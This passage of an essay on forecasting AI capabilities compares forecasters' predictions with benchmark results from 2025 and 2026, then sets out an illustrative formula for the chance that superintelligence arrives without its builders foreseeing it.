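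Prediction is less reliable outside controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers train all the models in the same way. In practice, developers change their data and methods from one model to the next, and the pattern frequently breaks down. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that reliable prediction "remains a challenge", despite many attempts.

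A common forecasting method predicts a model's loss from the amount of computing used to train it, and then predicts its test score from the loss. Researchers can fit the second step only if some models already score above chance, and at least one version of the method uses only models in which the ability has already emerged. The method is adequate for forecasting how much better a model will get at something it can already do a little, but it would be of little help in predicting an ability that no existing model had begun to show.

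### How well forecasters have done

Outsiders have made many public forecasts of AI progress, but developers seldom publish their own. Outsiders usually know less than developers, so their forecasting record probably exaggerates how often developers are surprised.

In a survey, 421 people predicted the best results AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with what happened.

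| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

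The forecasters did well on most of the tests, including one where scores rose twentyfold. They were furthest off on revenue, which depends on how useful people find the systems.

Longer-range forecasts have been much worse. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. The superforecasters also gave a 9.3 percent chance to the level AI reached on another mathematics test, while experts in the field gave it 21.4 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

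Scores on Tier 4, the hardest tier of the math benchmark FrontierMath, show how fast a result can go from improbable to expected. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored 6.25 percent. That October, bettors on the forecasting site Manifold thought the best score by the end of the year would most likely be between 10 and 20 percent (Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). Ten days before the year ended, the best score was 18.8 percent.

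They did much worse with 2026. In February, and again on 9 May, they gave a 4 percent chance that the best score would be 90 percent or more by the end of the year (Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

Errors in the test may explain part of the miss. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems on 12 June and removed seven others. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62 percent on the old version. The bettors had thought a score between 60 and 70 percent most likely.

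Bettors also expected a high score well before September. By 16 June, those on Manifold's broader question *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* gave a 98.9 percent chance that the best score would reach at least 80 percent that year. So Astra's result would have looked very unlikely four months beforehand, but no longer so a month later. If superintelligence arrived in the same way, it would surprise most people who had planned a year ahead, but its builders would probably know it was coming before they finished it.

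The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, and its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 percent in November 2026. The top score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, but such a rise hadn't seemed very unlikely. In February 2026, bettors gave about a one-in-three chance to a score of 40 percent or more by the end of the year (Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*).

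Forecasters in 2026 have mostly expected AI advances months too late, rather than years too late. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, where length is the time an expert would need. Experts surveyed that spring expected models to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)).

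Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made ten predictions about AI abilities in January 2026 and scored them in August. She had given five of them a 20 percent chance each. AI was still nowhere near planning a wedding for 100 guests, and she thought only one of the five, mathematics good enough for a top journal, had come true "in spirit". One in five matches a 20 percent forecast, although more than four months of the year remained. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected (Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026)).

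People have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), by the same team, found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

Broad averages have been easier to predict than single tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best model scored 154 on it around the start of 2026. The top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which pointed to about 169 by December. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in the autumn. A superintelligent system would have to be good at nearly everything, so its arrival should be more like a movement in the index than a jump on one mathematics test. This is some reason to expect warning,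 unless no test in the index measures the last missing ability.

### Abilities that developers did not train for

No company could train a system separately for each kind of intellectual work, so a superintelligent system would have many abilities that nobody had specifically aimed for. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is evidence of this on a smaller scale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its skill at finding weaknesses in software came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to restrict it to selected organizations.

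In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspects that these skills were less of an accident, and that Mythos was probably the first model a company had seriously trained for cybersecurity with reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because companies keep their training methods secret. Finding security flaws is also close to ordinary programming, so even if Anthropic never trained Mythos for it directly, the model didn't have to generalize far from programming.

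Developers can also foresee an ability they didn't train for. The UK's AI Security Institute judged Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models, but at a time when models were already improving rapidly at hacking. Two years before, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks. The best score on Cybench had more than doubled during 2025. A developer who followed those results would have expected a better coding model to be better at hacking too, even if they couldn't have predicted how much better.

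Forecasters did worse with biology, where companies presumably weren't trying to make their models more dangerous. Epoch AI reports that respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents had correctly doubted that models would invent truly new threats, but they hadn't expected models to give much practical help to people with little training.

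### More experiments with less attention to each

AI systems can do AI research, as the team of GPT-6 Astra copies did on architectures. This could make unforeseen success more likely by increasing the number of attempts, and perhaps their quality.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a METR study in which AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR considers this too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in an internal survey in April 2026, averaging a factor of 4. The update's own estimate is a factor of about 2.

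Faster coding speeds up only the coding part of a research project. If coding takes half of a team's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. The team may spend much of the other half waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

Early reports of AI making discoveries by itself were also exaggerated. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as saying that staff made several such claims in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview. When the company checked, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. That was in April, and by October an internal Claude model had found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm without human input, so these checks may understate what current models can contribute.

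Faster research would shorten any warning. If a company would normally have a year between an almost-superintelligent system and a superintelligent one, research at four times the speed would cut that to three months. People would also have less time to study each result. Shah argues that near misses would come first, but they give warning only if somebody notices them. If AI agents run 10,000 experiments a month and people read the reports on 100, the report on a near miss has a 99 percent chance of going unread, unless the agents or an automated check flag it. Developers could also use AI to look for near misses, and an agent that tested every new model thoroughly might give more warning than people do now.

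Each better AI system could also speed up work on the next. AI Impacts was unconvinced by this argument because feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough or long enough to dominate. However, it made that judgement before AI systems contributed much to AI research, and said it would reconsider if measurements indicated very fast growth. Measurements so far are too inconsistent to settle the question.

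### A rough estimate

The chance of an unforeseen success can be split into three parts:

a × r × [1 - (1 - q)^n]

Here a is the chance that present methods can reach superintelligence at all. If they can, q is the chance that any one major step, such as a new generation of models, reaches it, and n is the number of steps. The bracket is the chance of at least one success in n steps, as in the argument from rarity, and r is the share of successes that the builders wouldn't have foreseen. The factor a is outside the bracket because every step fails if present methods can't reach the target.

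The table uses n = 10 and compares a sceptic with an advocate of scaling. The middle rows change one of the sceptic's inputs at a time. All the inputs are illustrative, not measured.

| Whose inputs | a | q | r | Chance of unforeseen success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Sceptic, with the advocate's r | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Sceptic, with the advocate's q | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
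| Sceptic, with the advocate's a | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Scaling advocate | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% |

The input a matters most. Changing it alone multiplies the sceptic's answer by 16, while changing q alone multiplies it by only 1.6. The advocate's total chance of success in ten steps is 52 percent, so on those numbers the builders would be four times as likely to foresee superintelligence as to be surprised by it.

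Increasing the number of steps from ten to 50 raises the sceptic's estimate only from 1 to 2.3 percent and the advocate's from 10 to 16 percent. However many steps there are, the estimate can't exceed a × r. Automated research could have a larger effect than extra steps if it found new methods, which would raise the chance of reaching the target by some route, or if it made successes harder to foresee.

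Failures should also change the inputs. After ten steps without success, the advocate should lower a from 0.8 to about 0.58, because failure is more likely if present methods can't do the job. The sceptic should lower it only from 0.05 to 0.03.

The value of r depends partly on the other inputs. Before the first step, builders who shared the sceptic's view would put the chance of success at 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05). A success would be unforeseen under the 5 percent test unless something during development changed their minds. Builders who shared the advocate's view would start at 8 percent and would be surprised only if early results had misled them. So r is low when the builders are already optimistic, or when small models and partial tests give clear warning. The public forecasts suggest that such warning usually comes, but they concern tests that people had already written. Developers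 could measure their own r on lesser abilities by recording what they expect of each new model and publishing the results, including the misses.
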